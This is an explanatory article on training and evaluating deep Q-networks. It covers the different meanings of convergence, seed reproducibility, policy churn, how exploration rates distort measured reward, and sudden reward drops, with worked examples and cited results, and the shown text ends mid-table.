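# Can a Deep Q-Network Policy Be Trusted After One Training Run?

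## How a deep Q-network is trained, and what "converged" can mean

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to control something, such as a video game, a robot or the transmit power of a base station. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, with no examples of correct behaviour to copy. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained networks on seven Atari games from raw screen images. Engineers usually plot average reward per episode against training time, and they tend to call the network converged when the curve goes flat. People use "converged" for at least four different claims, and a flat curve is evidence for only one of them.

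### A cart on a short track

Suppose a cart is on a track with five positions, numbered 0 to 4. It starts each episode (one complete attempt) at position 1 and moves one place left or right at every step. Reaching position 0 gives a reward of 1, reaching position 4 gives a reward of 5, and either ends the episode. All other moves give no reward. The position is the state, the two moves are the actions, and a policy is any rule for choosing a move at each position. The return is the total reward collected in one episode.

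A DQN is based on Q-learning, which multiplies a reward k steps after the current one by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 5 at the right end, three moves from the start, is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. The reward of 1 at the left end is not discounted because it is only one move away.

The action value Q(s,a) is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. For the cart, Q(1,left) = 1, Q(1,right) = 4.05, Q(2,right) = 4.5 and Q(3,right) = 5. Each value follows from the next one along the track. For example, 4.05 = 0 + 0.9 × 4.5. An agent that knew these values would not need to plan. It could follow the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state. The cart problem has only six action values, so they fit in a table. An Atari game has far too many states for a table, so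 a DQN instead uses a network that takes the state as input and outputs one estimated value per action.

### The training loop

Training repeats the following steps, often millions of times.

1. The agent acts. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random; otherwise it takes the greedy action. (The random draw can land on the greedy action too, so with two moves and ε = 0.1 the cart departs from its greedy choice on 5% of steps.)
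2. The agent stores the transition, meaning the state, action, reward and next state, in a replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the oldest.
3. It draws a small random sample from the buffer, the minibatch, typically 32 transitions.
4. For each one it computes a target, r + γ max Q⁻(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Q⁻ is the target network, an older copy of the main network that the program refreshes at fixed intervals. If the episode ended on that move, the target is just r.
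5. A gradient step adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the target and the network's current Q(s,a).
6. The program lowers ε a little, until it reaches a preset minimum, the exploration floor.

Suppose the minibatch contains the cart's move from position 2 to position 3, with reward 0, and the target network currently outputs 0.2 for left and 2.0 for right at position 3. The target is 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. If the main network gives 0.5 for that move, the gradient step pushes that value upwards. The target is itself an estimate, well short of the true 4.5, and it improves only as the estimated value at position 3 improves. The step also shifts values at positions that were not in the minibatch, because the network uses the same weights for every state, whereas a table update would change a single entry.

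Mnih and colleagues added the replay buffer because successive steps are similar and because the current policy determines what data it is trained on. An agent that favors moving left collects mostly data from the left side, and the resulting feedback can trap the network in a poor solution or make its values diverge. DeepMind's 2015 version added a separate target network, which the 2013 algorithm lacked, to keep the targets fixed between refreshes. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there for the remaining nine million, so any reward recorded in that second phase comes from the greedy policy mixed with 10% random moves.

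### What a seed fixes

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists five sources of randomness in this loop: the initial weights, the exploratory actions, the minibatch draws, the environment, and the arithmetic of the graphics processor (GPU). A seed, the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, fixes the first three, as well as the environment if it is simulated. It does not control the GPU, where many operations give slightly different results from one execution to the next unless the programmer switches on deterministic versions.

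To measure how much each source matters, Nagarajan and colleagues trained DQNs on the Atari game Breakout, five runs per condition, and let one source vary at a time. With everything fixed, the five learning curves coincided exactly and ended at a score of 146.7. With only the GPU arithmetic free, the final scores averaged 126.5 with a standard deviation of 15.7, or 12.4% of the mean. Different initial weights gave 43.6%. The GPU figure is the more surprising, because those runs differed in nothing except rounding. A rounding difference eventually tips one choice of action, the new action puts different transitions in the buffer, and the runs drift apart from there. (Five runs give only a rough estimate of a spread, and the experiment could not separate the effect of initial weights from that of exploration statistically.)

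Even the fully deterministic program produced different curves on two machines with different GPUs and software versions. Current tools have the same limitation. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used deep-learning library, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also lists sensor delays on physical robots as a source of variation, and a seed cannot control these. Fixing the seed only makes a run repeatable on the same machine, so five identical curves from the same seed count as one observation.

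### Four meanings of "converged"

Someone who calls a DQN converged may mean that the average return has stopped rising (a plateau), that the weights have settled, that the greedy policy has stopped changing, or that the policy is optimal. The cart example is enough to show how these meanings differ.

Suppose its network ranks left above right at position 1. The greedy policy then collects a return of 1 in every episode, so the return curve is flat even though the policy gives up four fifths of the available reward. The curve also stays flat if updates flip the preferred move back and forth at positions 2 and 3, because this policy never visits them. It would stay flat even if the network's outputs for left and right at position 1 drifted from 1.0 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.7, because the weights would have changed but the action would not.

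If the network's weights stop changing permanently, so does its greedy policy, because the weights determine it. But that fixed policy can still be bad, and a policy can perform about as well as possible while its greedy actions keep changing.

That last case is common in real training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared a network's greedy actions before and after a single update, using states drawn from the replay buffer in 15 Atari games. In Double DQN, a close variant of DQN, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. The figure was still around 5% late in training, when performance no longer changed, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal. Few specialists expected this much "policy churn", as the paper calls it. When the researchers asked over 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how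 many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

Some of this churn is probably harmless. When two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny error can swap them with little loss in value, and a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest reduced churn substantially. But most of the swaps were between buttons that do different things in the game. Two checkpoints (saved copies of the network) taken a few updates apart on the same plateau can therefore be different policies, and the average return doesn't show in which states they differ.

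Engineers sometimes plot a second curve, the network's own predicted values. Mnih and colleagues did so because small changes in the weights led the agent into quite different parts of the game, which made their reward curves very noisy. The average predicted Q over a fixed set of states rose much more smoothly. This curve is useful for detecting divergence, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate. The cart's network could steadily predict 1.0 for left and 0.4 for right even if those values were wrong.

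### Reading a plateau: power control in a wireless cell

Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, trained DQNs to set the transmit power of a simulated base station. At each step the agent observes the channel quality h of each of N users, redrawn each time between 0.1 and 1, and gives each user 0, 1, 2 or 3 watts. That makes 64 actions for three users and 1,024 for five. The reward is the total data rate, the sum of log₂(1 + power × h) over the users, minus 0.1 per watt. Each run lasted 500 episodes of 100 steps, and ε fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first half. The replay buffer held 10,000 transitions, and the target network was refreshed every 100 steps. They ran ten seeds for each N.

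For three users the mean reward curve rose and then flattened, which Iradukunda and colleagues read as "convergence within the sample budget". For five users it rose more slowly, varied more between seeds and, in their reading, converged only partially. These are ordinary readings of ordinary curves. The policies behind the three-user plateau look rather different:

| Three users | Data rate (bits per channel use) |
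|---|---|
| DQN, worst of ten seeds | 0.62 |
| Random power | 2.22 |
| DQN, mean of ten seeds | 2.72 |
| Constant 2 watts | 3.07 |
| DQN, best of ten seeds | 3.70 |
| Neural contextual bandit | 4.01 |

The bandit in the last row is a network that predicts only the immediate reward of each action. Its score is about the highest any policy can achieve on this reward. Raising a user from 2 to 3 watts subtracts 0.1 from the reward and adds log₂((1 + 3h)/(1 + 2h)) to the data rate. That gain is about 0.115 at the worst channel, h = 0.1, and grows as the channel improves, and each earlier watt adds more than the third. Full power for everyone is therefore optimal in every state, and it yields 4.01 on average. No DQN seed reached that average, although the optimal policy is a single constant action.

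The height of the plateau could have revealed the problem. Full power earns about 311 reward per episode, constant 2 watts about 247, and random power about 177. In a companion test of exploration schedules on the three-user task, the DQN's last 30 episodes averaged about 196. The plateau was therefore much nearer to random behaviour than to the optimum, which the shape of a curve can't show without reference lines.

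To test whether the network needed more training with five users, Iradukunda and colleagues ran three seeds with four times the training. The mean data rate rose from 3.66 to 3.94, still far below the 5.12 achieved with a constant power of 2 watts.

The next channel state does not depend on the chosen powers, so the task does not require looking ahead, and Iradukunda and colleagues conclude that DQN is the wrong tool for it. Looking ahead may even do harm. With γ = 0.99, future rewards add the same large constant, a hundred or more, to the value of every action, while the last watt for a weak user is worth about 0.015. The size of the failure may therefore not carry over to other tasks, but a flat curve can coincide with a poor policy in any of them.

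### The guarantee for tables

The word "converged" also borrows some authority from a real theorem. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates of Q-learning approach the true action values with probability 1. Their version keeps a table and, after each step, replaces the entry for the state and action just tried by

(1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)],

where α is the step size. The theorem needs finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and step sizes that, for every state-action pair separately, add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first sum lets an entry travel any distance from a bad starting value. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify, and a constant step size does not. The first sum can be infinite only if the agent tries every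 action in every state infinitely often.

Even for a table, this guarantee holds only in the limit. The study also ran tabular Q-learning on the three-user wireless task, with channel quality sorted into five bins. The table had 8,000 entries and training lasted 50,000 steps, an average of about six visits per entry. The ten runs agreed closely, with a mean of 3.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04 (the DQN's was 0.94), but that mean is well below 4.01.

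The convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning does not carry over to a DQN. A DQN does not store a separate value for each state and action, so an update for one state changes the values of others, and common settings keep the step size constant. Watkins and Dayan noted that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a look-up table. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their method had no theoretical guarantee, though none of their runs diverged. Bista's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" among its practical pitfalls. The problem is not limited to large networks. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) show three runs of a simplified DQN on a two-state task. All three start from the same weights, but one ends at the best policy, one ends at a worse policy,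 and one oscillates between two poor policies.

Without a theorem, someone who wants to use a DQN has to gather evidence. The evidence they need depends on whether they want to know that one fixed policy is good enough or that the training procedure reliably produces good policies. An operator who needs 3.5 and has the network from the best wireless seed, at 3.70, can test that one network, and the seed that ended at 0.62 is irrelevant to the result. But an operator who plans to retrain at every new site is relying on the procedure, so the 0.62 is perhaps the most important number in the study.

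## What a minimum rate of random actions does to the measured reward

Engineers usually deploy the greedy policy without the random moves used in training, so the training curve measures a slightly different policy from the one they will use. In some tasks the two policies earn nearly the same return. In others the random moves eliminate most of the return, and occasionally the return would be lower without them.

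### Why practitioners keep ε above zero

The convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a schedule that lets ε fall to zero can break this condition. In *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025) trained DQNs to balance a pole. Among their exponential schedules, ε = 0.9999^t earned the most reward. Its probabilities add up to 1/(1 − 0.9999) = 10,000, so if t counts steps, even an endless run would contain only about 10,000 random moves. With a floor of 0.01, the agent makes at least one random move every hundred steps on average for as long as training lasts. The floor also helps the agent adapt if the task changes. Perkins and colleagues note, citing earlier theory, that this ability fades as ε decays.

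Random moves are also easy to program. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) point out in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that the rule for making them does not depend on what the network has learned, so a period of poor learning cannot make it worse, and that every sequence of actions keeps some chance of occurring. In practice, that chance may be far too small to find a better policy.

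A minimum rate of random actions may matter less than its popularity suggests. When Schaul and colleagues set ε to zero after the first 2% of training, Double DQN still learned well in many Atari games, because churn in the greedy policy made the agent try different actions anyway. Performance often collapsed when they also suppressed much of this churn. But churn is not always enough. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) built BTR, a descendant of DQN that also explores through noise in its network's weights. BTR scored 0 on the game Double Dunk without ε-greedy moves and 23 with them. On Phoenix and BattleZone, which demand very precise control, the same random moves lowered the score. Clark and colleagues chose to use them only for the first half of training.

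Testing has its own ε. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends keeping the two settings distinct and notes that testers usually choose a small value or zero. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, list the defaults of a research framework for DQN-type agents, and Dabney and colleagues give settings for versions of Rainbow, a DQN variant that combines six improvements:

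| Agent | ε late in training | ε in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine defaults (Castro and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Rainbow with ε-greedy moves (Dabney and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Rainbow with noisy weights only (Dabney and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| BTR (Clark and colleagues) | 0.01, then 0 from 100 million frames | 0.01, then 0 from 125 million frames |

Other recent work uses similar values. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) trains DQNs with a minimum rate of random actions of 0.01, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests Atari agents at 0.001. *CoupVisor* (2026), an adviser for the card game Coup, has a minimum of 0.05. All of these are below the 0.1 used in the first DQN.

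### The price of one fatal action

A floor of 0.05 sounds harmless, and whether it is depends on how much damage a single wrong move can do. Consider a task with |A| actions in which k steps of every episode are dangerous. At each dangerous step exactly one action is fatal, and the greedy policy never takes it. A random move is the fatal one with probability 1/|A|, so the agent survives each dangerous step with probability 1 − ε/|A|. The chance that an episode contains a fatal random action is therefore

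1 − (1 − ε/|A|)^k.

Take four actions and 20 dangerous steps, and suppose a clean episode returns 100 and a fatal one −500. The average return is then 100 minus 600 times the chance of a fatal action:

| ε | Episodes with a fatal random action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | −138 |
| 0.05 | 22% | −33 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 71 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 97 |
| 0 | none | 100 |

Every row describes the same greedy policy. An engineer who trains with a floor of 0.05 sees a plateau at −33 and may well discard a network that would never fail once the random moves stop. The engineer could also make the opposite mistake and keep a flawed network, because a policy that blunders in 22% of episodes with no random moves would also average −33. Running the network with ε at zero distinguishes the two cases. For a single bad episode, it helps to know which actions were random.

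When ε is small, the chance of a fatal action in an episode is roughly kε/|A|, where k is the number of dangerous steps and |A| is the number of available actions. The number of dangerous steps therefore matters as much as the floor on ε. With four actions and 200 dangerous steps, a floor of 0.01 leads to a fatal action in 39% of episodes, about the same as a floor of 0.1 with 20 dangerous steps.

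The exploration schedule can also produce a typical learning curve when the agent learns nothing. Suppose the network starts with the perfect policy and training never changes it. When ε is 1, nearly every episode is fatal and the average reward is about −498. The average rises as ε falls, then levels off at 71 when ε reaches a floor of 0.01. A curve that flattens just as ε reaches its floor is therefore weak evidence that learning has finished.

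The same arithmetic can rule out the floor as an explanation. In the wireless task of the previous section, a random move lowers the reward only on its own step. With ε at 0.05, a full-power policy would earn 95% of its usual 311 per episode plus 5% of the 177 that random power earns, or about 304. The DQN averaged about 196, so random moves explain very little of the gap between it and the full-power policy.

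### Walking along a cliff

The fatal-action example assumed that training finds the right greedy policy despite the accidents. Cliff walking, a standard textbook problem, shows why Q-learning can find that policy and how the same accidents lead another method to learn a different one.

The agent has to cross a grid 12 squares wide and four high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. A step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff. With ε, the probability of a random action, fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns this route, but the agent keeps falling off the cliff during training.

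Eleven of the 13 steps start next to the cliff, where one of the four moves leads over it. The formula gives a 24% chance of a fall on each attempt, or about one fall for every three episodes. These falls, plus the steps lost to detours and restarts, bring the average return during training to about −50, compared with −13 for the greedy policy.

SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training. The two methods differ in one term of the target. Q-learning uses the maximum value over the next actions, while SARSA uses Q(s′,a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, including random moves. SARSA's values therefore account for the reward lost when a random move takes the agent off the cliff. On each of the ten squares above the cliff, the agent has a 1-in-40 chance of stepping over, which reduces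 the expected reward by at least 2.5 per square and 25 for the whole edge. A route along the top row avoids this loss and takes 17 steps, only four more than the shortest route, so it collects more reward on average. If ε falls gradually to zero, the risk disappears and both methods end up taking the route along the edge.

A DQN uses Q-learning's target, so it estimates values as if the random moves will stop. If the agent does act greedily once deployed, the edge route is better and the training curves rank the two methods in the wrong order. If something in the real system still causes occasional wrong moves, such as a slipping wheel, SARSA's route is probably better and the training return was the more accurate forecast.

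### Phoenix with and without random moves

BTR's results on Phoenix show how large the effect can be in a trained network. Phoenix is an Atari shooting game in which the player has to dodge many projectiles by narrow margins. Clark and colleagues trained agents for 200 million frames and tested the final networks at three values of ε. They did the same for a variant without maxpooling, a layer that condenses the image features before the last part of the network. The scores are averages over three seeds:

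| Test ε | BTR | BTR without maxpooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330,000 | 406,000 |
| 0.01 | 194,000 | 171,000 |
| 0.03 | 94,000 | 86,000 |

Choosing one action in a hundred at random (ε = 0.01) lowered BTR's score by 41%, and choosing three in a hundred lowered it by 72%. The test ε also affects which network looks better, since the variant without maxpooling scores higher than BTR at ε = 0 but lower at ε = 0.01. This reversal is only suggestive, because the 95% intervals overlap at both settings (282,000 to 377,000 against 332,000 to 479,000 at ε = 0, for example). The paper is also inconsistent about the number of seeds, giving six for the intervals but three in the table of scores.

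The scores roughly fit a simple model in which points accumulate steadily until the game ends and every random move adds the same small risk of ending it. Under this model, the reciprocal of the score should rise linearly with ε. Based on BTR's first two scores, the model predicts about 106,000 at ε = 0.03, compared with a measured 94,000. For the variant, it predicts 79,000, compared with a measured 86,000. If the model is about right, a given ε lowers the score by a larger percentage when the greedy policy is better, because a policy that rarely dies by its own mistakes has more playing time to lose. Testing with random moves would then understate the differences between strong networks.

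Clark and colleagues switched ε, the rate of random actions, from 0.01 to 0 in their tests at 125 million frames. Their test scores can therefore jump at that point even if the network hasn't changed. On Phoenix, the final networks score 70% more with ε at 0 than at 0.01.

### When the greedy policy does worse

On Atari, the training curve often overestimates how well the deployed greedy policy will score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that ε-greedy policies tend to outscore greedy ones there. Schaul and colleagues suggest that random moves might lower the score where some actions are deadly and raise it where the agent needs to get unstuck.

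Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, designed a task in which a greedy policy gets stuck. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. After a wrong guess, it receives a reward of −1 and tries again with the same picture. They trained a DQN on a fixed set of pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, the DQN repeated that guess at every later step, because the greedy action depends only on the picture, which had not changed. A version that switched to random guesses after a first error did better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well in training.

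Random moves would partly hide this defect. With ε at zero, a stuck agent never gets free. With ε at 0.05, it has a 1-in-200 chance of picking the right category at each step, so it gets free after about 200 steps on average, which is a poor but finite result.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured a related effect on ProcGen, a set of games whose levels are generated by a program. He ran each of 48 trained networks, six for each of eight games, on levels it had not seen, once choosing actions greedily and once sampling them from the network's own probabilities. In the game miner, the sampled policy scored 5.93 and the greedy policy 0.60. Choosing actions uniformly at random scored 1.17, so networks that had clearly learned something scored worse than chance when they played greedily. In fruitbot, greedy play scored higher than sampling, 25.79 to 22.89,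 so no single correction factor could convert one kind of score into the other.

Keshari trained these networks with PPO, not DQN. PPO learns a probability for each action, so training improves the sampled policy, and the greedy policy is a by-product. For a DQN, as he points out, the greedy policy is the trained one, so the size of the miner gap is weak evidence about DQNs. He suspects that a greedy policy can repeat a failing sequence of moves where random play would eventually reach the goal, which could also happen with a DQN. He tested a competing explanation, that greedy play fails because several ProcGen buttons have the same effect. Merging those buttons did not raise the greedy scores in miner, which fits his suspicion but does not prove it.

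Greedy play can also look better than it deserves. The original Atari test environment is deterministic, so, as Nagarajan and colleagues observe, 100 greedy episodes from the same start are 100 copies of one episode. A policy that has merely memorised a good sequence of moves gets full marks. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which searches for the best sequence and replays it. On the game Asterix it scored 6,909 against a DQN's 3,501. They then made the environment ignore the agent's choice 25% of the time and repeat its previous action instead. The Brute fell to 308 and the DQN only to 3,123. (Both DQN figures come from agents trained under the same conditions as the test.)

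Making random moves with a small probability ε during testing is another way to expose memorised play, but it has two drawbacks. Uniformly random moves can be unfairly destructive. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop can cost a life, whereas an agent can often cancel a repeated action in time. Random moves also make networks harder to compare. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that once two networks choose differently, even identically seeded random moves occur at different points in the game, so part of the difference in score comes from the random moves. They instead tested greedily from 100 different starting positions.

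### Averages over a changing network

Even without random moves, a training curve can differ from the deployed policy's return, because the curve is usually a moving average over recent episodes and the network changes throughout them. The Double DQN of Schaul and colleagues updates its network once every 16 frames, so a hundred one-minute episodes at 60 frames per second span about 22,500 updates. If 60 of those episodes came from policies that average 100 and 40 from policies that average 0, the curve would show 60, though none of those policies averages 60.

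Published results contain averages of this kind. Keshari inspected the code behind twelve ProcGen projects, eleven of which tested their agents on unseen levels. Six of the eleven took their test scores from a running average collected during training, so those scores don't describe any single checkpoint. He did not measure how far these averages are from the final networks' scores. The practice may do little harm in some of the six, but nobody can tell from the average alone.

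There is still a reasonable case for reporting training returns. Machado and colleagues recommend the average return over the last episodes of training, 100 in their own benchmarks, as the standard measure on Atari. They expect a learning agent to perform well while it learns, and they want collapses in performance to lower the scores of unstable methods. Picking the best checkpoint of a run hides those collapses. If an agent will keep learning and exploring in use, its training return is close to the return it will get in use.

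The reward recorded during training is the wrong measure of a fixed policy, but the right one is easy to obtain. The engineer saves a checkpoint, stops the updates, and runs it twice from the same varied starting conditions, once with the random-action rate ε at its training floor and once at the value planned for deployment, usually zero. If the score rises without the random moves, they were lowering it, as in Phoenix. If it falls, the policy was relying on them, and the episodes where it now gets stuck are the ones to examine before deployment.

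## Sudden drops in reward: an unlucky episode or a damaged policy

Reward curves often fall sharply just when a DQN seems to have finished learning. In *Agent is suddently doing random actions and training diverge* (2021), a MathWorks forum question, a user named Reinforcement Learning describes a DQN meant to replace a controller. Every time the DQN was about to converge, it began to act seemingly at random and the reward collapsed. According to the accepted answer, this is normal, and the recommended options are to stop training after a stretch of good episodes or to train longer and see whether the agent recovers.

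Sudden drops in reward are common and can have different causes. A random action or a rare event can ruin one episode while the policy stays the same. An update can make the greedy policy worse. The network can also gradually lose what it learned about a rare disaster, until the greedy policy leads to it again. The forum user had tried exploration rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so many of the moves were random, and the reward curve could not show whether the policy had also changed.

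### One bad episode

Suppose, as in the earlier fatal-action example, that a clean episode returns 100 and a fatal one −500. One fatal episode lowers a 100-episode moving average by 6 points. The average stays 6 points lower for 100 episodes, then jumps back up when the fatal episode leaves the window. If an update has broken the policy so that every episode is fatal, the average drops another 6 points with each new episode.

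Unlucky episodes can also cluster. With a floor of 0.01 and 20 dangerous steps, 4.9% of episodes contain a fatal random action and the average return is 71. But about 1 in 18 windows of 100 episodes contains nine or more of these episodes, which lowers the average to 46 or less. Over several thousand episodes, the curve will probably show a few dips this deep even if the greedy policy is perfect throughout.

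A rare event in the environment, such as an unusual starting position or a gust of wind, causes the same kind of dip in the curve but is more worrying. If the greedy policy fails whenever that event occurs, it had this fault before the dip and will still have it after the curve recovers.

### Updates that change the greedy policy

The network keeps changing while the agent plays, and a single update can change the greedy action in many states, an effect called policy churn. Schaul and colleagues found that an update changes the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a descendant of DQN with a built-in memory and minibatches 80 times larger. At roughly 10% per update, a DQN that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in an average state. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changes its answer for an average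 image only about ten times.

Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of churn one at a time. Giving the agent duplicate actions barely affected it. Churn also stayed high when they trained the network on data from a frozen copy of a good policy, and when they replaced Q-learning's estimated targets with the actual returns. In these experiments, only freezing every layer except the last reduced churn by much. They suggest that churn requires both noisy updates and a deep network in which any update can affect every state and action.

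Clark and colleagues measured churn in BTR, their DQN descendant, on the shooting game Phoenix. One gradient step changed the greedy action in 3.8% of states. In separate tests, they removed Munchausen, which adds a term to the target that favours actions the current policy already prefers, and IQN, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average.

| Agent on Phoenix | States changed per gradient step | Value gap between top two actions | Score at ε = 0 |
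|---|---|---|---|
| BTR | 3.8% | 0.282 | 330,000 |
| BTR without Munchausen | 11.0% | 0.055 | 184,000 |
| BTR without IQN | 0.5% | 0.180 | 187,000 |

The two reduced versions score almost the same, although one has 22 times as much churn as the other. The amount of churn is therefore a poor guide to policy quality. These figures come from the final networks of three seeds on one game. BTR uses minibatches of 256 transitions, compared with 32 for Double DQN, so the 3.8% and the 9% do not describe equivalent updates.

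Most of these changes must do little damage, or no DQN's reward would ever stay level. In many states the action hardly matters, for example while a character is falling, and different routes often lead to the same place. The network is also most likely to swap actions with nearly equal values. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network prefers the worse of two actions when the difference between its two estimation errors exceeds the true gap in value. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the network picks the worse action 24% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only about once in 5,000 times when the gap is 0.5.

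A policy can lose its whole return when an update reverses its preference between two actions, even if their values are close. In the earlier example of the cart on a five-position track, with a reward of 5 at the right end, going right from position 2 is worth 4.5. Going left is worth 3.645, or 19% less, because the cart can turn round at position 1 and still reach the reward of 5. Suppose an update reverses the network's preference at position 2 and changes nothing else. The cart now moves back and forth between positions 1 and 2 forever, so its return is 0. The value of 3.645 applies only if the cart makes one wrong move followed by good ones, but the changed policy makes the same wrong move every time the cart reaches position 2.

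During training, the agent usually recovers because it experiences the results of its mistakes. As the cart moved back and forth between positions 1 and 2, the new data would pull the inflated value of going left back towards 3.645, and the cart would turn right again. Schaul and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a copy of a good network kept training on data from the frozen original but never acted on its own estimates. Without this feedback, the copy's policy could become unstable and collapse, even though the data was good.

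Recovery can also be slow or fail. *Ctrl-Z* (2019), a paper on recovery from large drops, notes that a bad update can lead the agent to collect data too poor for a quick recovery. A checkpoint saved at the bottom of a dip never recovers if the engineer deploys it without further training. If drops keep returning, the cause may be a lasting oscillation between policies.

### Mechanisms and remedies in deep Q-learning

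Chen and colleagues (August 2026) also describe what they call a self-reinforcing trap. After a rewarded move, an update raises the value of the action a in state s. The next state s′ usually looks similar, so the value of a rises there too. The maximum in the target is then more likely to select a again, which raises the target and the original value further. If the same transition with reward r repeats in this way, the value approaches a limit of r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. That is far too high if the agent can collect the reward only once.

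As evidence, they counted how often the best-rated next action matched the action just taken in the Atari game Alien. The game has 18 actions, so chance would produce about two matches in a minibatch of 32, and the count was consistently higher. This is fairly weak evidence for a trap, because continuing in the same direction is often correct in a maze game like Alien. Their remedy prevents the target from using the same action again after a positive reward. It clearly improved returns on Alien, but on Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout the agent without the rule did about as well or slightly better.

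Another mechanism is uneven weight growth. When an agent reuses stored data heavily, a few weights can grow much larger than the rest of their layer, and the network may then adapt less easily. Chen and colleagues track this with the spike ratio, the largest absolute weight in a layer divided by the 99th percentile. If the ratio passes a threshold, their program resets the layer. Resetting clearly helped only on the game Alien, and they warn that it can destroy useful structure. Engineers who use resets should log them, since a reset can cause a drop in reward.

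Their agent averages the values of several networks to reduce estimation noise. Increasing the number of networks from 2 to 16 improved results in most of the four games tested. On 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of experience each, the complete method had a median score of 1.045, compared with 0.917 for BBF, a strong earlier agent. A score of 1 is human level. The complete method's mean score was lower than BBF's, at 1.80 against 2.25. These scores don't measure how often either agent's reward drops suddenly.

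### Return landscapes in continuous control

Researchers have measured more directly how often one update ruins a policy in continuous control tasks, where an action is a set of real numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. A standard DQN needs a finite list of actions, so they use other methods, including PPO and the actor-critic methods SAC and TD3, which train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value.

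*Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) found that an actor-critic agent could learn to balance a pendulum or hop almost optimally, then become arbitrarily bad one step later. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem through the return landscape, which maps a network's weights to its return. If the landscape is rough around a policy, small changes to the policy's weights can produce very different returns.

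Rahn and colleagues took 600 checkpoints of policies controlling a simulated four-legged robot, 200 each from PPO, SAC and TD3. They updated each checkpoint once with each of 1,000 different batches of data, producing 1,000 separate policies, and ran each policy for 1,000 steps. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and every test began in the same state, so bad luck within an episode could not explain differences in return. They then calculated the left-tail probability, which is the share of updates that reduced the return to less than half its most common value.

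Suppose every update to policy A gives a return of 3,000, while 90% of updates to policy B give 3,300 and 10% give 300. Both average 3,000, but only policy B can fail after an update. Similarly, among the real checkpoints with similar average returns, some had almost no left tail, while others failed after up to roughly 10% of updates.

The failures came from sudden missteps rather than generally worse movement. On a two-legged walker, successful and failing policies from the same checkpoint earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing ones fell. On a running robot whose episodes don't end after a fall, the failing policies got stuck and sometimes recovered. A short test could easily end before the misstep.

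Rahn and colleagues also averaged the weights of pairs of checkpoints in varying proportions. Mixtures of two checkpoints from the same training run almost never collapsed, while mixtures from different runs often did. This suggested that a safer policy might be easy to reach from a risky one, so they modified TD3 to estimate the left tail after each proposed update and undo the update if the tail got worse. Within 40 gradient steps, this reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did, but it requires many extra test episodes per update.

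Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried a cheaper approach with PPO. Their critic predicts the distribution of returns, and the training rule penalises distributions with extreme tails. The table shows how much the return varied after single updates, as a standard deviation averaged over ten seeds:

| Task | PPO | PPO with tail penalty |
|---|---|---|
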